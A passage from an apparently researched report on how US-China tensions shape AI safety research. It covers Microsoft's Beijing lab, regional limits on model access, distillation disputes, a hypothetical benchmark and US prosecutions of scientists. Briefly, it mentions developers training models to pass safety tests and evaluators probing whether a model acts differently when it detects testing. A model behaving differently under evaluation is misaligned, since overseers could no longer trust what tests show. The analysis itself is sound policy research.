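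Microsoft had begun to limit its Chinese contacts by then. In May 2022, Chinese media reported that the company would stop recruiting students from universities with military ties, according to *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create*, an opinion piece in The Dispatch that criticizes the company's silence about the report. By January 2024, Microsoft had confirmed to the Times that it blocked hiring from such universities and working with them.

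### The move to Vancouver

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was seeking visas to move leading AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. The newspaper's sources said the move could affect 20 to 40 people, according to JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*. That would have been between a tenth and a fifth of the about 200 staff the laboratory had early the next year. According to Daily Hive's account of the same report, the motives were concerns that Chinese companies might poach the researchers or that officials might harass them.

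Microsoft disputed this, saying that the number was wrong and that there was no "so-called Vancouver Plan" (quoted in Business2Community). It said it was opening a Canadian laboratory, aligned with the one in Beijing, to work more closely with its engineers in Vancouver. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) adds that the staff would come from Microsoft laboratories around the world, including China.

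The two accounts were closer than the denial implied. Seven months later, Microsoft told the Times that it would move some researchers from China to Vancouver. Two people told the newspaper that the site was also a backup in case more researchers had to leave China. Microsoft never published its own figure, so the estimate of 20 to 40 cannot be verified.

Accounts conflict more sharply over whether Microsoft considered closing the laboratory altogether. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, told the Times in January 2024 that there had been "no discussion or advocacy" to close it. The article's sources said the idea of closing or moving it had come up, although the company's leaders supported keeping it in China. In August 2026 Reuters cited two people who said Microsoft had considered a shutdown and then decided to relocate some of its best staff instead (published in The Standard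 as *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*). Lee may have meant that nobody formally proposed closing the laboratory. Otherwise his denial is hard to reconcile with the accounts of two sets of insiders, given more than two years apart.

### The relocation offers of 2024

In May 2024 Microsoft asked a much larger group of employees in China to consider moving abroad. The Wall Street Journal put the number at 700 to 800, most of them working on machine learning and cloud computing. Microsoft said the optional transfers were a regular part of managing a global business, according to Business Standard. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions* cites one source who said employees who declined could stay in their teams, and another who said Microsoft had stopped hiring in China.

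Reuters later reported a higher figure, saying 1,000 top engineers were offered moves to the United States or three other Western countries that year. The Journal may have counted only the first round. On either count, most of these people worked outside the research laboratory. Even if all of its roughly 200 staff had received offers, at least 500 of the Journal's 700 to 800 people would have worked elsewhere in the company.

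Only about a third accepted, according to Reuters' sources. If the figure of 1,000 is right, some 670 did not. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and live near their families. If the offers were meant to keep skilled people away from Chinese competitors, they probably failed with many of those who mattered most. These engineers might have left anyway, because US export controls had already cut them off from some of the best chips and models, making a job at Microsoft in China less attractive to ambitious researchers.

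### What the laboratory may not study

Microsoft has restricted the laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition, and artificial images, sound and video. It says it also keeps researchers there away from politically sensitive work. People with knowledge of the matter told the Times that staff in China could not join the small Microsoft teams with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Colleagues in Vancouver could freely use OpenAI's systems and the computing power needed for advanced research.

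These limits affect safety research too. People with early access to a model can find dangerous behaviour while the developer still has time to fix it before release, but the Beijing staff had no early access to GPT-4. They could still study it after its release, and in November 2023 the laboratory used GPT-4 to label answers in its own research on the values of language models. A limit on synthetic media might also rule out work on detecting faked videos, depending on how strictly Microsoft applies it.

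The limits were partly a response to Washington. The Biden administration privately asked Microsoft about the laboratory while drafting restrictions on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The Times' sources described hypothetical risks that China could hack or infiltrate the laboratory and that the laboratory's researchers could leave for Chinese companies close to the government. Keeping GPT-4 and quantum computing out of Beijing reduces what an intruder could steal but does little about departures, since researchers take their general skills with them.

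### Microsoft's laboratory in 2026

The laboratory was still open in September 2026. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore site opened in July 2025 with support from the country's Economic Development Board, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Microsoft Research Asia launches Singapore Lab to drive AI innovation* (2025). Microsoft said it would do basic research there, work with local industries and train people from the region. Reuters reports that the Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo sites opened after the United States began restricting AI exports. The expansion also gives Microsoft somewhere to put researchers if Beijing becomes untenable.

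It is unclear who runs the laboratory. The *About us* page lists Samir Mittal, a vice president of research and development, under "Leadership". A biography published by Microsoft Research gives Lidong Zhou's title as managing director, a post he took up in 2021. One of the pages may be out of date, or Mittal and Zhou may hold different jobs.

Other people connected with the laboratory's future have left. Peter Lee's departure from Microsoft became public around the start of October (Stiffler's *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart* (2026)). Lee had already stopped running Microsoft Research, but the laboratory loses one of its most senior public defenders. On 28 September Microsoft named Qi Zhang chair of its Asia-Pacific research and development group, replacing Yongdong Wang, who retired (Eastmoney's *张祺任微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026)). Neither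 change shows that Microsoft has new plans for Beijing.

Several reports of Microsoft's wider retreat from China concern parts of the company other than Microsoft Research Asia. Chen, in *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*, describes the closure in early 2025 of the IoT & AI Insider Lab in the city's Zhangjiang district. Microsoft Research Asia still lists its own Shanghai site, which is in the Xuhui district. Jungco (2026), in *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*, covers cuts that affected 200 to 400 people in the cloud business as both countries tightened their data rules. Reuters found from company filings that at least 15 Microsoft branch offices and joint ventures in China had closed in five years.

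Microsoft attributes the state of its Chinese business to competition, regulation and technological trends. Five company sources told Reuters that lost trust between Washington and Beijing had done major damage. These explanations overlap, because governments that distrust each other write rules that make foreign companies less competitive. Microsoft considered leaving the Chinese market in 2023 but stayed, partly because Chinese companies with customers abroad, such as ByteDance, buy its cloud services, and partly to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Access to engineers is a reason to keep a research laboratory in particular.

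### Google, and Chinese laboratories abroad

Google ended its search business in mainland China in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks. Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested this was an overreaction. In 2017, the year Tsinghua students won Google's robustness contest, the company announced an AI centre in Beijing. By January 2024, Google was among the American companies that had gradually reduced their presence in China, according to the Times.

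Chinese companies have also run laboratories abroad. Baidu and Tencent both set up AI research in the United States, and one member of the runner-up defence team in the 2017 contest came from Baidu's laboratory there. Alibaba's Singapore office, where much of the MultiJail team worked, let the company recruit doctoral students from a university outside China.

The closures at IBM and Amazon had no measurable effect on joint safety research. None of the safety projects in the earlier sections is known to have depended on either company's Chinese laboratory or on Google's Beijing centre. Former employees of these laboratories may have taken up safety research elsewhere or given it up, but paper counts can't be used to link such changes to a closure.

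### Did Microsoft help China or itself?

Critics say Microsoft trained the people who built a rival industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* claims that the company's Beijing laboratory trained thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers, and that Microsoft passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance. In January 2024 the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for the laboratory to close. "No American company should be partnering with China in any way on AI," Hawley wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*.

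The later careers of former staff support part of this. Some took senior posts at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and others helped found Megvii, a facial recognition company that has contributed to China's surveillance network. Reuters also found alumni among the leaders of SenseTime and DeepSeek. These careers show that the laboratory was an important training ground, but not that Microsoft handed over secret technology, a more serious accusation that needs separate evidence. They also don't show what would have happened without the laboratory, since many of these people were talented enough to find good training elsewhere.

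Lee and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended the laboratory internally, arguing that it had produced critical breakthroughs. The best-known example is the residual network, a design that Kaiming He's team introduced in 2015. But the team published the method, so other companies in both countries could use it. Kaiming He later worked at Facebook, so American companies gained alumni of the Beijing laboratory too.

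Smith defended the laboratory more broadly, saying that countries succeed when they "learn from the world". A presence in Beijing gives Microsoft contacts that it could not get from reading papers. In March 2026, for instance, Microsoft Research Asia reported that it had helped organize the awards ceremony of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. People who work at such events learn which young researchers are promising and what other laboratories are trying. The value of these contacts is hard to measure, and Microsoft has not published an estimate.

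Critics also accuse the company of inconsistency. In a blog post, Smith warned about China's growing importance in AI and urged the United States to lead "among other nations committed to democratic values". The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the post for leaving out Microsoft's own part in building China's AI industry. The complaint is partly fair, but a company can believe both that China is a serious competitor and that hiring its scientists is worthwhile.

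Closing Microsoft's laboratory now wouldn't recover the knowledge that alumni took with them, which is already in China. The transfer offers of 2024 suggest that closure would also send many of the remaining staff to Chinese employers. An American official worried about helping a rival therefore has a reason to keep the laboratory open with limits on its work. The case for closing it is stronger if it is still training many new people, because each year adds to the supply of trained people. Microsoft's reported halt to hiring in China would weaken that case if it applied to the laboratory and lasted.

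### Following the researchers

The best available evidence on safety research comes from the careers of a few people. If the transfers had broken up cross-border work, these people would probably have published fewer joint papers after 2023.

| Researchers | Earlier post | Later post | Joint work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing Xie and Xiaoyuan Yi | Microsoft Research Asia, 2023 | Still there in March 2026 | Papers with four American universities |
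| Jindong Wang | Microsoft Research Asia, January 2024 | William & Mary, by July 2025 | Benchmarks paper with Xie and Yi |
| Wenxuan Zhang | Alibaba, October 2023 | A university in Singapore, by 2025 | The *MPO* defence paper, with Monash University |

The American partners joined Xie and Yi's research on the values of models during the retreat, and the group kept working in Beijing through the Vancouver transfers and the relocation offers. In March 2026, Microsoft Research Asia still described Xie and Yi as staff.

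This is only one group, and a group that survived is easier to trace than one that dissolved. A researcher who moved to a Chinese company and stopped publishing would disappear from the published record. Xie and Yi might also have found more partners if American universities had been less wary of Beijing. Their work shows only that the transfers did not prevent joint safety research at the laboratory.

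It is unclear whether politics had anything to do with Jindong Wang's move, since researchers often leave company labs for universities. Wang kept writing with former colleagues, just as Zhang kept working on multilingual jailbreaks after leaving Alibaba.

Shi reports in *Lead Microsoft AI scientist Li Hongzhi joins China's Tongji University* that Li, a former head of generative AI at Microsoft Asia, joined the Shanghai university after more than ten years at Microsoft Research. The move doesn't fit the story of a Chinese brain drain. Shi describes it as a return to China, so it doesn't show that the Beijing laboratory lost a member of staff either. Li's earlier research was on machine intelligence, which could lead to work on safety or on something else.

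Relocation also distorts the count of joint papers. A paper by a Microsoft researcher in Beijing and a professor in Chicago counts as joint. If the researcher moves to Vancouver and the same two people write another, it does not count, because the addresses are now Canadian and American. But a paper the researcher writes from Vancouver with a colleague still in Beijing does count, although both work for the same laboratory. TrustLLM would not have counted as joint if Xie and Wang had been in Vancouver at the time, since the conference version had no other Chinese address.

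Closing the Beijing site could do more damage than these researchers' moves have, because the laboratory also helps fund outside research, as it did for Tsinghua's 2017 contest team. Researchers can keep writing to old colleagues after they change jobs, but a university group that lost the laboratory's funding would have to replace it.

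## Western companies' limits on model access from China

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't offer their models directly to users in mainland China or Hong Kong. A safety researcher at Tsinghua or HKUST therefore can't open an account to test them. These limits come mostly from the companies' own terms rather than American law, so they differ between companies.

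### OpenAI's list

As of June 2026, OpenAI supported its API in Taiwan and Singapore but not in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI warns that using its services in unsupported places, or offering access to them there, "may result in your account being blocked or suspended". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, customers from supported countries may also have trouble logging in while visiting unsupported ones, so an American professor could lose access during a month at Peking University.

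The Chinese government had long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still build software on OpenAI's API until July 2024, when the company began blocking their traffic. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that OpenAI gave no specific reason. Chinese competitors immediately tried to win over these developers. Baidu and Zhipu each offered 50 million free tokens and Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. At 500 tokens per question and answer, 50 million tokens would cover 100,000 exchanges, enough for a large benchmark.

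OpenAI's block on access from China still let Microsoft sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure. Microsoft said in 2024 that customers in Hong Kong could use the models on Azure, and it directed mainland customers to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. Microsoft could therefore accept a university that OpenAI had turned away. OpenAI has since tightened its control over resellers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that, from 20 November 2026, services that give their users direct access to OpenAI's models need its approval.

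### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic restricts access based on who owns a company as well as where its users are. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese firms were still reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, so the company barred entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

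Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to 森焱's *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制* (2026), it excludes anyone physically in an unsupported region, even an employee of an American company. It also excludes businesses that are registered or headquartered there, or controlled by people or entities there, along with those businesses' users and employees, wherever they are. The limits still apply when Claude is bought through a cloud platform or reseller. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that the rule dated from the year before, though some Russian outlets reported it as a new ban. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications.

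The policy has some odd results for the researchers in earlier sections. Xing Xie and Xiaoyuan Yi work for Microsoft but can't use Claude because they are in Beijing, while their former colleague Jindong Wang can use it in Virginia. Alibaba's researchers in Singapore can't use it because of their employer. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Illinois can, since neither test concerns nationality. Nationality may still matter in practice, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Anthropic may have had other reasons for those closures.

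Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services. It also fears that Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. Another concern, which is commercial as well as strategic, is that Chinese developers could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American ones.

### Google, Hong Kong and the June directive

OpenAI and Google have supplied companies that Anthropic excludes. In July 2026 they confirmed selling advanced AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), which reported this, is based on a Financial Times investigation. The Pentagon accuses all three parent companies of military ties. The sales were legal because American export controls applied to particular entities and places, and Singapore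 was not one of those places.

Google also says that its services are available in Hong Kong, so a Hong Kong laboratory may be able to test Google's model, Gemini, but not Claude. 森焱 (2026) reports in *菲爾茲獎物理學家科大演講開 Claude 遇地區限制 香港不在支援名單* that a notice about Claude's regional limits appeared during a lecture by the physicist Edward Witten at HKUST in November 2026.

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar people outside the United States from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lawton, 2026, *中國 AI 廠諷美國管制 AI 封鎖境外用戶 智譜 AI 全開放*). This cut off researchers in Britain and Canada too, so having a Western co-author did not guarantee access. On the day of the order, Zhipu opened its GLM-5.2 model to everyone and declared that frontier AI belongs to all. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

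### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers legitimately distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers and reports much larger numbers.

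| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

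The American government took the companies' side. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese firms. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms also use, some of them on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and described them as smears (Stan, 2026, *China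 rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry's comparison is fair with respect to the technique, but it doesn't address the charge of fraudulent accounts, which would break the rules regardless of how the account holders used the models' answers.

It is harder to say how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the number of exchanges is a crude measure, because adding another model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse. Anthropic's own experiments, however, show that Claude's full reasoning is valuable to a copier. A model trained on it scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The comparison doesn't show what the student would have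 scored without any data from Claude.

Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. New API accounts can't change the part of a conversation that Claude has already reasoned about. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests the newest defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

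### A benchmark with ten models

Suppose a team wants to measure how often ten models give unsafe answers. Two are from OpenAI, two are from Anthropic, one is from Google, and five are open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Where each author works determines which of the ten they can test.

| Author's workplace | OpenAI (2) | Anthropic (2) | Google (1) | Open-weight (5) | Total |
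|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University in Beijing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| University in Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Alibaba's Singapore office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| University in Illinois | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The table is based on the assumption that Google doesn't serve the Beijing author, and it leaves out resale. If Microsoft's arrangements from 2024 still hold, OpenAI's two models could also be available in Beijing and Hong Kong, but Claude would still be unavailable.

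If the Beijing authors worked alone, their "safest model" would only be the safest of five, and they couldn't compare proprietary models with open ones, which was one of TrustLLM's main results. They might also have trouble grading the answers, since many of the studies in earlier sections used an OpenAI model as the judge.

The team can test all ten models if it has a partner in Illinois. It writes 2,000 prompts and sends each one three times because answers vary, for a total of 6,000 queries per model and 60,000 overall. The Illinois author has to send at least the 12,000 queries to Claude, and all 30,000 queries to proprietary models if the rest of the team is in Beijing.

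Queries like these look a little like distillation. Anthropic says the signs of an attack are huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content that would be valuable for training. Benchmark queries are also repetitive, but they normally come from one account rather than hundreds. Anthropic says its detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, so with ordinary prompts it would wrongly block fewer than 12 of the 12,000 queries on average. A study that asks Claude to set out its reasoning would probably have more queries blocked. Since late September 2026, the team would also have to pay for the blocked queries.

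Blocked queries are at least visible. The American security agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, the company mistakes the benchmark for an attack and alters a tenth of the answers, and graders judge 20% of the altered ones unsafe. The team would then measure

$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 5.6\%$$

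and report a rate 40% too high, without any sign that something had gone wrong. The advice doesn't prove that any company does this, but an evaluator would want a company's assurance that it doesn't.

If one of the companies then updates its model, testing the new version takes another 6,000 queries, and only the Illinois author can send them to Claude. If that author is a student who graduates and leaves the project, the Beijing authors can keep only half of their table up to date. A replacement with a new API account could repeat the basic test, but not every experiment. For example, an evaluator may want to keep Claude's reasoning but delete an earlier message that hinted at a test, to see whether the model then behaves differently. The limit on editing conversations prevents this on new accounts, including those of Western researchers.

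The study is easiest to reproduce with the open-weight models. A reader in Shanghai can download the same parameters and repeat the test years later, but has to trust the reported Claude results. The team could publish every answer so that others can regrade them, but developers could also use the answers from leading models as training data. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company SenseTime of buying such transcripts from resellers.

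Tests of Chinese models can also be unreliable if a researcher runs them over the internet. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period, and it accuses DeepSeek of forwarding some requests too. If this is right, a laboratory that tested Kimi through Moonshot's API while requests were being forwarded may have unknowingly measured Claude's safety. Running downloaded parameters avoids the problem.

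### Western co-authors and open-weight models

Joint authorship is one way to keep proprietary models in a study. BabelSafe relied on GPT-5, which co-authors in Illinois and Chicago could use under OpenAI's terms. Their co-author at Fudan could contribute to the design and analysis without an account. OpenAI's terms forbid offering access in unsupported places, so a co-author can send results to Shanghai but can't share a login with anyone there.

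Access limits also change who controls a joint project. The Western partner, who has the account, decides when to run the tests and sees the raw answers first, and a Chinese partner who suspects a mistake has to ask for another run. Chinese limits on sending data abroad can make the Western partner depend on the Chinese one.

The other adaptation is to study open-weight models, as *MPO* and the self-distillation work did. The researchers could retrain these models, which they couldn't have done with Claude in any country, but their results cover only open models.

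WIRED's count of papers at NeurIPS 2025 suggests that open models have become common on both sides. Besides the 106 Chinese papers that featured Llama, it found more than 60 papers from American authors that used Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). The papers counted may involve retraining a model, testing it or building on it. The count is poor evidence that access limits drove Chinese researchers to open models, because the Americans could use every model in the ten-model example and many of them still chose Qwen.

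### Security and outside scrutiny

The limits have a security rationale as well as a commercial one. Anthropic says the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks don't carry over to a model distilled from it, so a copy could be nearly as capable but much less safe. The company also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

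But rules about who may open an account mainly restrict people who follow them. A professor in Hong Kong who follows Anthropic's terms, for example, can't check whether Claude refuses dangerous requests in Cantonese. The Alibaba campaign in the table began eight months after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, and it was more than nine times the size of the three campaigns in the February report combined. The technical defences of October 2026 seem to have done far more than the rule to stop distillation.

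Many of the people barred by these rules have ordinary purposes. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were civilian science, though some could also have had military or other harmful uses.

Exempting safety researchers from the limits would add few queries. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to match the benchmark's 12,000 Claude queries in about six minutes. Volume is an imperfect guide to abuse, though, since the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February involved only a little over 150,000 exchanges. Impostors are a bigger problem. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened its checks on all three. A scheme for Chinese academics would attract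 the same abuse unless somebody verified each applicant's laboratory and purpose.

In biology, Anthropic favours trusted access programmes that would let verified users do beneficial work its filters would otherwise block. Verification would draw partly on information about the user's institution. The published regional rules include no similar route for safety researchers in China, although Anthropic's February statement rules out only "commercial access" there.

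A company could also run the tests itself, or have a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them. Researchers in Beijing would submit a fixed set of prompts and receive the model's answers. Nobody in China would need a login, and whoever ran the tests could inspect the prompts first. But the company could train its next model to pass the test, unless an outside body ran it and kept the prompts secret. A fixed set would also miss failures that appear only when testers adapt to a model's replies, as Concordia AI's team did with DeepSeek's model.

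## US prosecutions and university research-security reviews

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. Some defendants were professors accused of hiding work in China from their universities or funders. None of the joint safety projects in the earlier sections is known to have led to a charge, but these professors, like the people who write joint papers, had posts, students or grants in both countries. Since the programme ended, the government has relied mostly on conditions on research funding, which it tightened sharply in 2026.

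### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter national security threats from China, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The department wanted more prosecutions for trade-secret theft and a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", its term for people such as university researchers who might pass technology to China without being spies in the usual sense.

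The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so the best count comes from Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review. In December 2021, they identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nineteen of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That share understates the department's record, because some defendants were in China and other cases were still open. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. China's recruitment programmes mostly target scientists of Chinese origin, which could explain part of this figure, but biased selection of defendants would produce the same pattern.

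Over time the cases shifted from espionage towards undisclosed ties to China. About half of the new cases in 2020 concerned research integrity, usually because a scientist had not disclosed a Chinese post or grant. Professors who apply for federal money have to list their other jobs and funding. If the list is incomplete, prosecutors can charge a false statement, or wire fraud on the theory that the agency paid because it was deceived. They don't have to show that any secrets or technology went to China.

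### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and false statements, alleging that he had hidden a post at Beijing University of Technology in order to work on NASA projects. Federal law forbids NASA to spend money on joint work with China. The FBI had first investigated Hu as a possible spy but found no grounds for an espionage charge. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. That September the judge acquitted Hu on every count because the evidence did not show intent to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

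Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on 14 January 2021, but his case never reached a jury. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return. Their main allegation was that he had left several Chinese affiliations out of a grant application to the Department of Energy. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT's president replied that this was an agreement with MIT, not a payment to Chen.

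The case failed when Department of Energy officials told prosecutors that the application had not required Chen to list those affiliations, and that listing them would not have changed the decision to fund the work. Investigators could have asked the department about this before arresting him. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 20 January 2022, a little over a year after the arrest. "I know I will never be the same Gang Chen again," Chen said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump's Troubled 'China Initiative' After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

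Other academic cases ended in convictions. In December 2021 a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, guilty of lying to federal investigators about his ties to Wuhan University of Technology and a Chinese recruitment programme, and of failing to report the related income. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, and he lied directly to investigators, which is much easier to prove than an omission from an ambiguous form.

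### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, announced the end of the Initiative on 23 February 2022. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) connects the decision to the high-profile cases the department had lost against scientists of Chinese origin. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that real security concerns had driven the department's actions, and said the programme had usefully focused attention on China. But he said that grouping cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or viewed people with family ties there differently.

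Olsen also cited scientists' complaints that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere. He argued that this was a security problem because the United States needs to attract researchers, and investigators need the trust of the communities that Beijing targets.

Olsen promised that the division would supervise investigations of academics and weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, and the connection to national or economic security. That test would probably have ended Chen's case early, because an omission is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision, and the agency had said that Chen's would not have. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would also be less likely to face charges. The department could still prosecute academics, and civil or administrative penalties remained available.

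Some members of Congress wanted the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up a similar one called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Fear, output and co-authorship

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. The respondents were not a random sample, and worried scientists had more reason to answer. Many who had thought about leaving may also never do so. The survey is good evidence that fear was common, but it can't separate the effects of the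 China Initiative from those of the pandemic, anti-Asian violence or relations with China.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang (2024) studied how investigations into foreign ties affected scientists' output. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began these investigations in 2018. Using publication records for more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared Americans who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues with Americans who had collaborated with people in other countries.

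The method subtracts one group's change from the other's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists with Chinese partners went from 5.0 papers a year to 4.8, while those with partners elsewhere went from 5.0 to 5.1. The estimated effect is

$$(4.8 - 5.0) - (5.1 - 5.0) = -0.3 \text{ papers a year}$$

The team found a relative fall in productivity among scientists with Chinese partners, and the fall was clearer when the team accounted for the papers' impact. The estimate is causal only if productivity in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That is plausible for 2019, but less so after the pandemic began, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did. Another limitation is that the study covers the life sciences, where laboratories need samples and equipment that work on a language-model benchmark does not.

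In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the Initiative. After it began, the average quality of these researchers' publications fell relative to that of other Chinese researchers, and they moved away from American co-authors. This comparison has the same weakness, since the trade war and visa restrictions also affected people with American ties most.

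| Study | Comparison | Covers AI? | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Xie and colleagues | None (survey) | Only as part of science generally | Weak |
| Ruixue Jia and colleagues | Americans with Chinese partners and with other foreign partners | No, life sciences | Moderate |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with and without American partners | Only as part of science generally | Moderate |
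| Quincy Institute | Totals before and after 2017 | Yes, by topic | Weak |

*U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a Quincy Institute think-tank paper that argues for keeping cooperation open, has the broadest figures. The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors fell 18%, from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. American papers with European Union partners grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, and those with India nearly doubled, so Americans had not lost interest in foreign partners generally. But the number of papers with Chinese partners peaked a year before the China Initiative began, and papers published in 2018 mostly report earlier work, so something else must have contributed to the decline.

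China may have needed foreign partners less. According to the Quincy Institute, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to under 18% in 2023. Some Chinese groups also avoid American partners because these ties could damage their members' careers.

Joint work on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54% over ten years, according to the paper. This is the figure closest to AI safety, but it covers only one topic label in a database, and researchers change what they work on. Joint papers on "topic modeling", an older way of sorting documents by subject, fell by 51%, which may partly reflect the arrival of language models that do the job better. Joint work on AI safety itself shows no similar collapse. China was still the largest foreign partner in Bucknall and colleagues' chart in 2022, though it could have kept that rank while the number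 of joint papers fell. No study has isolated the Initiative's effect on safety research.

### Conditions on research money

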